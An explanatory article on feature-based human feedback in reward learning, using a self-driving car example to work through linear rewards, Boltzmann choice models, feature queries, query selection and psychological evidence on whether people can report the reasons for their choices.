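# Understandable Reward Features: Can Human Feedback Rely on Them, and What Happens When Learned Features Cannot Be Read?

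## What are reward features, and what is feature-based feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want a machine to do from their words and actions. It produces a reward function, which gives higher scores to behaviour the person wants more. A robot can then look for the behaviour that scores highest. In much of this work, the reward function takes as input a short list of measurable aspects of behaviour, called features, rather than the raw behaviour. People can comment on these features as well as on the behaviour as a whole. For example, "I preferred the first drive" is ordinary feedback, but adding "because it kept further from the lorry" makes it feature-based feedback.

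Suppose a self-driving car has to learn how its passenger likes to travel. Driving has been a stock example since Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used it to explain that people might learn a reward function instead of writing one because it is hard to specify exactly how the things a driver wants trade off against each other. Most passengers can say that they care about speed and safe distances, but hardly any could say how many extra metres of gap would make up for arriving a minute later.

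### Features, weights and the linear reward

One run of behaviour is a trajectory: the sequence of states the car passes through (its position, heading and speed, and where the other cars are) together with the actions it takes. A feature assigns a number to each moment of a trajectory. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, gave their simulated car seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

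r(x, u) = θ · φ(x, u) = θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + … + θ₇φ₇(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the action, φ (phi) is the list of feature values and θ (theta) is the list of feature weights. The sign of a weight determines whether more of that feature raises or lowers the reward, and its size determines by how much. Summing r over a trajectory gives the total reward, R = θ · Φ, where Φ lists the total of each feature over that trajectory.

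Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the reward is a linear combination of known features. "Known" is important here because it means the designer supplies φ and the learner only has to find θ. A few dozen answers from one passenger can be enough to estimate seven numbers, but not an arbitrary function of camera images. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University, gives this as the reason for using features, since a robot that learns from its user after deployment collects little data and so has to search a small space of possible rewards.

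In a made-up example, a car coming up behind a lorry can hang back (trajectory A) or overtake (trajectory B). A totals 4 on speed and 8 on distance to other cars, B totals 7 on speed and 6 on distance, and the two are equal on everything else. For a passenger with a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on distance, A is worth 4 + 16 = 20 and B is worth 7 + 12 = 19, so this passenger slightly prefers to hang back.

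### Learning the weights from choices

The car has no direct access to the weights. It observes choices, and it needs a model of how choices depend on weights. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. If a person picks option c from a set of options C, then

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

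With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical method for scoring things from paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to chess ratings. The difference in reward between two trajectories predicts which one the person picks, just as the difference in Elo points between two players predicts which one wins.

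The rationality coefficient β (beta) sets how reliably a person's answers follow their true reward. At β = 0 the answers are random. In the lorry example the two rewards differ by 1, so the passenger picks A with a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, mistakes disappear. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for good-enough options. The larger the average shortfall in reward that the person tolerates, the lower the β. At least one flaw is known in the formula as a model of people, which is that errors vanish when one option is far better, whereas real raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random.

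The car learns the weights using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights θ. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability of that answer under θ, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

If the passenger takes the wheel and demonstrates, the same formula applies, but the set C is far larger because it contains every trajectory the passenger could have driven. That can make a demonstration very informative, but nobody has written the set down, and a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds other difficulties: many reward functions fit the same demonstration, someone has to be able to perform the task well, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, Basu and colleagues recall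 an earlier study of theirs in which people thought they wanted a car that drives as they do but preferred a more defensive one.

Comparisons are much easier to give, but they carry much less information. With a linear reward and a reliable passenger, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. Choosing A over B establishes only that the weight on distance is more than one and a half times the weight on speed. That is true of the passenger with weights 1 on speed and 2 on distance, but also of a passenger who dislikes speed (weight −1) and does not care about distance (weight 0). On an empty motorway, the first wants the car to go faster and the second wants it to slow down. More comparisons would eventually tell the two apart, but asking them why they chose A could do it straight away, since the first would point to distance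 and the second to speed.

### Four ways to give feedback about features

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish feedback on raw instances, such as a recording of a drive, from feedback on abstract features of them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, after surveying 141 papers. With a household robot, giving an action a score out of five is feedback on an instance, while saying that you like the yellow tablecloth in summer is feedback on a feature. Metz, Lindner and colleagues add a third level for remarks about the feedback itself, such as a user's warning that poor eyesight makes small objects hard to tell apart.

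One way a passenger can give feedback at the feature level is to name the feature behind a choice. Basu and colleagues showed people two drives, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. The answer is one item from the list φ. Kaufmann and colleagues classify this as "importance" feedback and treat it as a supplement. It adds information to a comparison but could not teach a reward function alone, because a feature is important only to a particular judgement.

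A passenger can also compare two drives on one feature at a time, for example by saying whether the speed was better in A or in B. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked questions like this about mushrooms that varied in six ways, including colour, shape and smell. They applied the choice formula separately to each feature's contribution to the reward. The answers are good evidence of whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, but weaker evidence of how much it matters relative to the others.

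Marking features as relevant is less specific, since the person need not say whether each one makes an option better or worse. Peng and colleagues also use the features people leave unmarked. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, their method treats every other feature as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms to make new pairs, which it adds to the training data with the same label. One answer therefore yields several training examples, but they are wrong if the person also cared about weight and forgot to mention it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method for marking images, in which people highlight the parts that mattered to their comparison.

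The passenger can also give reasons in words. This is the most natural form of feedback and the hardest to use, because a sentence has no reward of its own and must be linked to trajectories or features. For a flight-booking task, Peng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to turn each description written by a real user into yes-or-no marks on a list of eight features.

In their experiments, combining comparisons on single features with marks of relevance gave more accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when few features mattered. They also studied the effort this took from users, in three groups of twelve. People who compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who gave plain comparisons. People who did all of that and also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the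 plain group. This pattern is odd, and the groups are too small to settle it. The experimenters also gave participants the reward functions to work from, so the study tested whether people can report known weights, which is easier than finding their own.

### Where the features come from

A designer can write the features down, as Basu and colleagues did, so that each one has a definition and can have a name. The weakness is that the designer may leave out something that matters. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to list in advance everything a person may care about. If the passenger hates harsh braking and no feature measures it, no setting of θ can express that. Worse, the car will interpret the passenger's choices using only the features it has, and may mistake the dislike of harsh braking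 for a dislike of speed.

A neural network can learn its own features from data. Christiano and colleagues trained a deep network to predict reward from observations and actions, with no hand-engineered features, using people's comparisons of pairs of short clips. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. The earlier methods they built on assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features and handled much simpler problems. However, the quantities that a network learns to compute in predicting reward are unlabelled. Bobu and colleagues, relying on their judgement as reviewers rather than on measurement, rate the interpretability of feature sets as high. They say only that a learned embedding, in which a network learns all the dimensions together, "may be interpretable to the system designer", and they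 describe learned representations as difficult for end-users.

The newest source of reward features is a language model. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a user watching a robot carry coffee says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it proposes a name for a new feature and writes the code that computes it. It can then widen the feature from laptops to all electronics, and drop features that no longer matter. A feature made this way starts from the user's own words, which is an advantage over a network's internal quantities, but the code may not measure what the feature's name describes.

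### The problem, and three senses of "interpretable"

Basu and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty as a limitation in 2018. Their questions depend on the assumption "that the features of the reward function are interpretable" and that someone can explain them to end-users. "This was the case in our application," they wrote, "but it will not always hold." Deep networks were already learning features directly from sensorimotor data, and researchers were still working out how to interpret those features. The most informative feedback therefore requires features people can talk about, but the methods that save designers from listing features may not produce them.

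Much depends on what "interpretable" means, but researchers often don't define it. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent, and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition or a way to measure it. Work on feedback needs to distinguish three senses of the word.

A feature is readable by an engineer if the engineer can tell from its name, formula or code what it computes. The first feature Basu and colleagues list, which falls off exponentially with distance from the centre of the lane, is readable in this sense. So is the logarithm of humidity, although Zytek and colleagues give it as an example of a feature that ordinary users may not be able to reason about. An engineered feature known only as "x12" is not readable, at least until somebody provides its formula.

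A feature is explainable to an end-user if someone can describe it so that the person recognises it in behaviour. For example, the exponential can be described as "how well the car keeps to the middle of its lane". A description in plain English can still confuse people. Zytek and colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners, experts in their field, who were confused by hand-picked features with labels such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

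A feature may also match a concept the user already has. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit the one in front if neither changed speed. A passenger can easily understand this, but their unease on the motorway may depend instead on how large the lorry looks or how hard the brakes came on. In Bobu and colleagues' formal account, people judge behaviour through their own representation of the task, the robot interprets the judgement through a different one, and a mismatch can produce the wrong reward. They measure the match by how closely a linear combination of the robot's features can reproduce the person's. This standard is sensible for learning a reward but too lenient for asking people about individual features. If a passenger's idea of a rushed drive corresponds to a combination of forty network units, the car may still learn the right reward, but the passenger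 has no single unit to name. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view about bounciness, colour or size.

Asking a passenger which feature was behind a choice requires this last sense as well as the second, because the question has a true answer only if a feature on the list, or one close to it, influenced the passenger's judgement. A passenger who merely understands the list can still pick a feature from it, and the car will treat that pick as evidence.

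## What does a question about features add, and what does it take for granted?

Questions about features came to robotics from text classification. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), people taught a program to sort documents into categories by labelling whole documents and commenting on single features, which in text are typically words. They picked out more than half of the most relevant features, and labelling a feature took them much less time than labelling a document.

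Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, tried the idea on a robot that learns tasks from a human teacher. To find out what people ask when they are the learners, they showed 12 volunteers videos of four simple tasks and answered their questions. Of these questions, 82% were about features, such as whether other colours would do. Another 14% asked whether an action was right, and 4% asked for a demonstration. When the robot asked the questions, people thought its feature questions were the smartest, although they found it easier to say whether the robot had performed the task correctly. Cakmak and Thomaz noted that the method works for documents because words mean something to people, whereas a robot's features may have technical names and arbitrary numbers for values.

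These earlier questions were about whether a feature matters to a task in general. Basu and colleagues' question to passengers is about a single choice, so the car can use the answer, like a comparison, as evidence about the weights.

### The model of a feature answer

A combined query asks for a preference between two drives, A and B, and for the feature most responsible. The car interprets the preference with the Bradley–Terry formula. For the feature answer, it needs the probability of each possible answer under each candidate set of weights, and Basu and colleagues propose

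P(f | θ) = exp(β_f θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β_f θ_i |ΔΦ_i|), with the sum running over every feature i on the list.

ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two drives' totals for feature f. β_f is a rationality coefficient for feature answers, separate from the coefficient β_c for comparisons. The formula is a softmax, like the Boltzmann model of choice, so the most likely answer is the feature with the largest product of weight and difference. Lane-keeping is therefore the wrong answer if both drives keep to the lane equally well, even if the passenger cares about it most.

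As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight, so it gives the wrong probabilities for features the passenger dislikes. One of the seven driving features is closeness to the edge of the road. A passenger might have a weight of −1 on that feature and 0.2 on speed, and compare two drives that differ by 2 on each. With β_f at 2.5, the formula gives a 0.2% chance that this passenger names the edge, although the edge accounts for most of the preference. Taking the absolute value of the weight too raises the chance to 98%. The two versions agree when the weights are positive. The omission may be a slip, because the formula that Basu and colleagues used to estimate β_f from real answers puts the absolute value around the whole product.

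Basu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the comparison answer and the feature answer, as if the two were independent once the weights are fixed, so that a passenger who makes a mistake in the comparison can still give a useful feature answer. With three or more features, however, the formula can give the highest probability to a feature that counted against the passenger's choice. Suppose one feature favours A by 3 points of reward and two others favour B by 2 points each. The passenger prefers B and, if asked why, would presumably name one of the two features that favour it. The formula instead gives a probability of 86% to the feature that favours A, because its contribution is the largest. Basu and colleagues mention that this could be fixed by allowing only features whose contribution agrees with the choice, but they did not adopt the fix.

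### A worked update

Suppose the car is considering only two sets of weights for two features, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and gives each a probability of 0.50. It shows the passenger two drives, A and B, where A exceeds B by 2 on the first feature and by 1 on the second. Let β be 1 for comparisons and 2.5 for features. Basu and colleagues used 2.5 in most of their simulations, although a pilot study had suggested 3.8. The passenger prefers A and names feature 1.

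| | Weights (0.8, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Probability of preferring A | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Weight × difference for feature 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight × difference for feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of naming feature 1 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Belief before the query | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after "A" | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Belief after "A, because of feature 1" | 0.80 | 0.20 |

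The car learns almost nothing from the comparison, because A is the better drive under both candidate sets of weights. The passenger's reason does distinguish the two, because a passenger with the second set would usually have named feature 2. If this passenger had named feature 2, the car's belief in the first set would have dropped to 0.04.

The example favors the feature question. If the car had shown a drive that was ahead by 2 on the first feature and behind by 2 on the second, the two candidates would have predicted opposite choices. The comparison alone would then have moved belief from 0.50 to 0.77, and the feature answer would have raised it to about 0.99. So part of the benefit of a feature answer is that it makes up for a badly chosen pair.

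A question about features can also provide more information than a comparison. A comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit, while a choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits. A reliable comparison puts one boundary on the possible weights, and naming one of seven features adds six more, because the named feature's product must be at least as large as each of the others.

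### Choosing which drives to show

Since the choice of pair matters so much, Basu and colleagues had the car choose it, using the volume removed as the criterion. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights under which that answer was unlikely, and the car picks the query with the largest expected total reduction before rescaling. This expected reduction is 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the car's predicted probability of answer a. It is 0.30 for the comparison in the table and 0.50, the maximum for two answers, for the better-chosen pair, so the criterion picks the right one here.

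The score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, and an answer can be unpredictable because the question is bad. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that, for ordinary comparisons, a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Their argument also applies to combined queries. If two drives are identical, every difference is zero and all 14 answers (two drives times seven features) are equally likely, so a question the car can learn nothing from gets the maximum score of 0.93. Basu and colleagues avoided this extreme case because the car chose from a prepared pool of 7,000 queries, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations.

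Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead. This is the car's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the passenger's weights were known. It favours questions whose answers the car cannot predict but the passenger can give with confidence. In their user studies, with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot arm, people found these questions easier than those from volume removal, which produced several pairs that they could not tell apart.

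Basu and colleagues dealt with hard questions in another way, by letting passengers answer "I don't know" to the feature part. The car then learns from the comparison alone. They assumed that people skip when no feature stands out, and used a pilot study to set a threshold: with seven features, a person skips if every feature has a probability between about 8% and 21%. In a simulation with one true reward and 40 queries, allowing skips raised the total probability on weights close to the truth from 0.6 to 0.8. When they also built the skipping rule into the choice of queries, so that the car could avoid questions likely to be skipped, that probability fell to 0.23. They had expected an improvement and suspected that the volume criterion caused the drop. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

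### What the experiments found

In the main simulations, Basu and colleagues drew up 20 true rewards over the seven driving features and let the car ask up to 40 queries, either plain comparisons or combined ones. Combined queries did better on all four measures, with both perfect and noisy users. The car assigned more probability to the true weights and to weights near them, its best guess was closer to the right direction, and it lost less reward when it drove by that guess. With perfect users, the effect on the direction of the best guess was the weakest of the four (p = 0.02).

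The simulated users in these runs generated their answers with the same formula that the car used to interpret them. The results therefore show how much the car can learn if people answer as the formula describes, but they aren't evidence that people answer that way.

In a pilot study with "a few real users", Basu and colleagues estimated the users' true weights, then looked for the rationality coefficient that best fitted their comparisons. It was 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also answered feature queries. If two drives' rewards differ by 1, a user with a coefficient of 1.6 would pick the better drive 83% of the time, and a user with a coefficient of 5.65 would pick it 99.6% of the time.

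Having to give a reason may make people think harder about the choice, and most participants felt that the feature questions helped them compare. But the two methods also showed people different pairs. Combined queries tended to pair drives that differed on very few features, which are probably easier to compare with or without a feature question. Separating these explanations would require showing both groups the same pairs.

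The distinction matters in practice because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward learning. If one candidate reward puts A ahead by 1 and another puts B ahead by 1, a single mistaken answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of 5 at a β of 1.6 and by a factor of 284 at a β of 5.65. A car that used the higher β for harder pairs would give far too much weight to each answer.

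In the main user study, 10 undergraduate and graduate students each answered 20 queries of each type. The car learned two rewards per person, then drove with each one in 10 new situations without further training, and the participants compared the drives. They chose the drive from the reward learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on how well it matched what they wanted and what they expected a car to do, whether they would ride in it, and how it balanced safety and efficiency.

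Ten people is a small sample. The margin of error on the 74% lies between about 9 percentage points, if their 100 choices were all independent, and about 27, if each person made the same choice ten times. With a margin of 27 points, the result would be compatible with no preference. The comparison also used equal numbers of queries, but 20 combined queries yield up to 40 answers, and Basu and colleagues report no answering times. So the study does not establish that a feature question is a better use of a passenger's time than a second comparison.

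The setting was also very favourable. Every participant had driven for at least a year, and drivers already watch and talk about speed, lane position and distance to other cars. Even participants with a limited technical background had little trouble with the feature questions. That is encouraging for driving, but it is weak evidence about tasks that people don't already have words to describe.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 350 comparisons of an off-road robot's routes, with reasons ticked from a fixed list that included "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness", and trained a neural network to predict both the preference and the ticks. In one setting, adding the reasons raised the share of successful runs from 66.7% to 73.3%. A penalty on large or jumpy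 rewards, which requires no human input, raised it to 75.0% by itself, and the two together reached 78.3%. When the learned reward counted for more, the penalty alone reached 81.7%, and adding reasons to it lowered success to 73.3%, though the robot kept further from obstacles. Three annotators who judged the routes without knowing which method had produced them rated the penalty alone about as highly as the combination.

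One possible explanation is that Nayak and colleagues make much weaker use of a reason than Basu and colleagues. In the softmax model, naming a feature directly raises the estimate of that feature's weight. In the network, a tick for "safe clearance" only affects the internal layer that the two predictions share, and nothing specifies that more clearance should mean more reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to match each reason to an input of the reward function, but a reason loses most of the influence that made it so effective in the worked example.

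### Asking about one feature at a time

Peng and colleagues tie features to rewards more tightly. Their total reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for each feature, such as a mushroom's colour. The training objective penalises wrong predictions about which mushroom a person prefers and wrong predictions about which colour, shape or smell they prefer. Giving the two penalties equal weight worked best.

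The other half of the method is swapping the features the person did not mention. If k features go unmentioned, there are up to 2^k − 1 ways to swap some or all of them, so the number of new examples grows quickly with k. With six features, a person who names three gives the learner up to 7 extra pairs, and one who names only one gives it up to 31.

To test this, Peng and colleagues simulated mushroom foragers whose preferences depended on all six features, on three or on only one, with two reward functions of each kind. They tried plain comparisons, each half of the method alone, and both halves together. The full method beat the other three, and its lead was largest when only one feature mattered, which the arithmetic of swapping would explain. Labels from the user study, which covered the same six reward functions with 30 queries per person, produced the same ordering. The full method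 also beat plain comparisons on 20 reward functions in the flight-booking task. These experiments test generality better than a single driving simulator does, but in all of them the designers supplied a short list of separate features and built the true reward from it.

Swapping can also mislead, as the earlier lorry example shows. The passenger with a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on distance preferred to hang back and, asked why, would mention distance. The method then swaps the two drives' speeds and keeps the label. The new label happens to be correct, because the preferred drive is now both faster and further from the lorry. But the preferred drive is slower by 3 in one pair and faster by 3 in the other, so the two pairs together suggest that speed does not matter to this passenger, when in fact it matters but less than distance. Other answers may correct the error, provided the passenger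 mentions speed in some of them.

The swap also has to be possible. An experimenter can give one mushroom the smell of another without changing anything else, but nobody can give the car that hangs back the speed of the car that overtakes without also bringing it closer to the lorry. If the reward takes only a list of numbers, the learner can swap two of them whether or not a drive with those values could exist. If it takes video or text, someone has to produce the altered version. Peng and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, using the example of changing how toxic a passage is without changing its other features.

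### Four conditions

Both methods depend on the same four conditions, which follow from the product θ_f |ΔΦ_f| in the softmax formula. Each feature must have a description, because the person chooses the answer f from a list. The person must be able to perceive the feature's value, because the formula assumes that they respond to the difference ΔΦ_f. They must also be able to assign credit, that is, to tell how much the feature contributed to their preference. Finally, the machine's feature must match its description, because the person answers based on the description while the machine updates the weight on its own Φ_f.

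A robot could describe a feature by interacting with the scene instead of using words. In the study by Cakmak and Thomaz, people handled the objects or otherwise interacted with the scene in 62% of their questions, for instance by holding a block level while asking whether they could lower it without tilting it. Either way, the description has to fit how the person already thinks. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people who want to learn about a subject may be content with features they can understand, whereas the child-welfare screeners they worked with needed features that were meaningful within the way they already made decisions. Passengers are like the screeners, because the car asks about a judgement they have already made.

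People can understand a feature without being able to perceive differences in it. "Speed" is a clear description, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether they would rather a robot arm reached for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They handle this by including an "About Equal" answer and a minimum difference that a person can perceive. At the value they used, two equally good options produce that answer 46% of the time. However, the threshold applies to the reward as a whole. A passenger may notice a change in speed more readily than a slight misalignment with the road, and neither Basu and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues allow for such differences between features. Some features can be impossible to see at all. A passenger could understand "wear on the brakes" and still have no idea which of two recorded drives caused more of it.

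Assigning credit is the most demanding of the four for the person. Suppose a passenger's weights are 0.4 on smoothness and 0.6 on safety, and the preferred drive scores 2 higher on smoothness and 1 higher on safety. Smoothness contributed 0.8 to the preference and safety 0.6, so the correct answer is smoothness. A passenger who answers "safety" because it matters more to them in general has answered a different question. The car will infer that they probably weight safety at least twice as heavily as smoothness, when the real ratio is 1.5. Whether people can report such contributions accurately is a psychological question that neither study tested, since Basu and colleagues had no independent record of what drove each choice and Peng and colleagues gave participants the weights. Comparing drives on one feature at a time is easier in this respect, because a person can prefer the speed of A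 without knowing how much speed mattered, but marking the relevant features does require credit assignment.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, take some of this burden off the person by having the robot name the feature. Because people cannot attend to everything at once, their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient in each query, and a coefficient of zero means that the person ignored that feature. For example, before showing two ways of carrying a cup of coffee, the robot says that it is unsure about the distance to the person and asks the user to focus on that. Among 12 participants, this improved the learned reward after 10 queries and made the questions easier to answer. Some participants still disliked it. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. The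 simulations showed a related problem. When only one feature was in doubt, the benefit peaked early and then declined, because answers about that feature alone contain no information about how it trades off against the rest. Naming the feature also still requires a description that the user understands.

The last condition, that the machine's feature means what the description says, can fail even for a feature written by hand. A designer could fairly describe the exponential feature as keeping to the middle of the lane. If its scale is one metre, the feature differs by 0.39 between a car in the exact centre and one half a metre off, but by only 0.09 between a car two metres off and one three metres off. Most passengers would see the second gap as larger. If a passenger names lane-keeping as the reason for preferring the car that is two metres off, the formula can fit that answer only with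 a very large weight on lane-keeping, because the weight multiplies such a small difference. The car then learns the wrong weight even though the passenger understood the description, saw the drives correctly and gave an honest reason, and nothing in the answer would reveal the error.

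## Can people say which feature drove their choice?

A passenger can understand every feature on the list, see both drives clearly and still give the wrong reason for preferring one, because they may not know what influenced their judgement. Psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about how much people know about such influences.

### Plausible reasons

The best-known case for scepticism is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Nisbett and Wilson. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. People also reported influences that had no effect.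 In another experiment, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a film. They rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead somebody to make it, not by remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should be able to explain the choice equally well, which Nisbett and Bellows tested. Women read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee at her interview. They then rated her and estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. The estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of her intelligence, but between −0.31 and 0.14 for ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. A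 second group, who never read the application, guessed the effects from a short description of each detail. Their guesses correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the first group's estimates.

If passengers answer like this, "because it kept further from the lorry" may only reflect what people expect passengers to care about. The car would count each repetition as new evidence about this passenger, although that expectation could have been built in from the start. In the earlier worked update, naming feature 1 favoured one set of weights over the other by a factor of 3.6. Five such answers would favour those weights by a factor of about 600, even if all five came from the same stock idea.

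The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the job-application study rests on only five details, so a value of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The correlations also compare group averages, so they cannot show whether an individual woman knew what had swayed her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify the proper targets of introspection.

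Even so, position effects are awkward for feature queries, because no designer would list position as a feature. A passenger who tends to prefer whichever clip comes second still has to name speed, lane-keeping or another listed feature, unless they say "I don't know".

### When reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their choices correctly when those causes are noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. Speed and distance to other cars are fairly noticeable and plausible causes. The strongest evidence that such reports can be accurate comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In its first studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people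 rated how much they had cared about each attribute, and Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the choices.

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study another person's choices and work out that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers probably knew something about themselves that the observers could not work out from their choices.

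These results are much more encouraging for feature queries than those of the stocking study, but they come from favourable conditions. The experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table gave every attribute a name and a value. A passenger who watches two drives has no such table, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured personal characteristics predicted it. It would therefore be hard to tell in advance which passengers' reasons are reliable enough for a car to use.

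The ratings also described 100 choices together, whereas the answer to a feature query describes what decided a single choice. The study better supports asking people directly how much each feature matters. It also raises doubt about the linear reward itself, because only 40% of participants seemed to weigh all the attributes as that model assumes. The others used shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute.

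### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own method was to ask people to explain choices they had not made. In the original experiment, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. This effect, known as choice blindness, is weaker for moral and political opinions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

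Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that companies use to train language models. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases.

The written justifications are more informative than that figure. In 34.5% of cases, the justification drew on the answer the person had actually chosen, so they still remembered something they had liked about it. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer. Only 21% clearly drew on the rejected answer. One of these praised "a clear list of steps", which the chosen answer did not contain. A system that learned from such reasons would give more weight to lists, even though the person had rejected the answer with the list.

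The conditions made the swaps easy to miss. The justification page showed only one answer, whereas professional labelling tools often show both. Many preferences were also probably weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. And failing to notice a swap does not prove that people are wrong about their reasons when nobody deceives them. But the experiment shows that a fluent reason is poor evidence of an accurate one, because the justifications for unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

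Wrong answers are also hard to spot later. When Wu swapped 10% of the preference labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% halved the average margin by which it scored the better response above the worse one.

### Neglect or indifference?

People may also fail to act on a feature they care about because they are focused on something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot determine from these demonstrations whether the teacher is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

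The usual Boltzmann model has a single rationality coefficient β. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖΦₖ(τ))

Here τ (tau) is a demonstrated trajectory, k is the number of features, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each β measures how reliably the teacher acted on that feature. If β for the laptop is 0, its term disappears whatever the weight θ is, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight. A teacher with a weight of 2 and a β of 0 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 0 and a β of 1. More generally, behaviour depends only on the product of the two, so halving θ has the same effect as halving β. A robot that assumes one β for all features will infer that a teacher who neglected the laptop doesn't care about it, and will carry the coffee close to the laptop.

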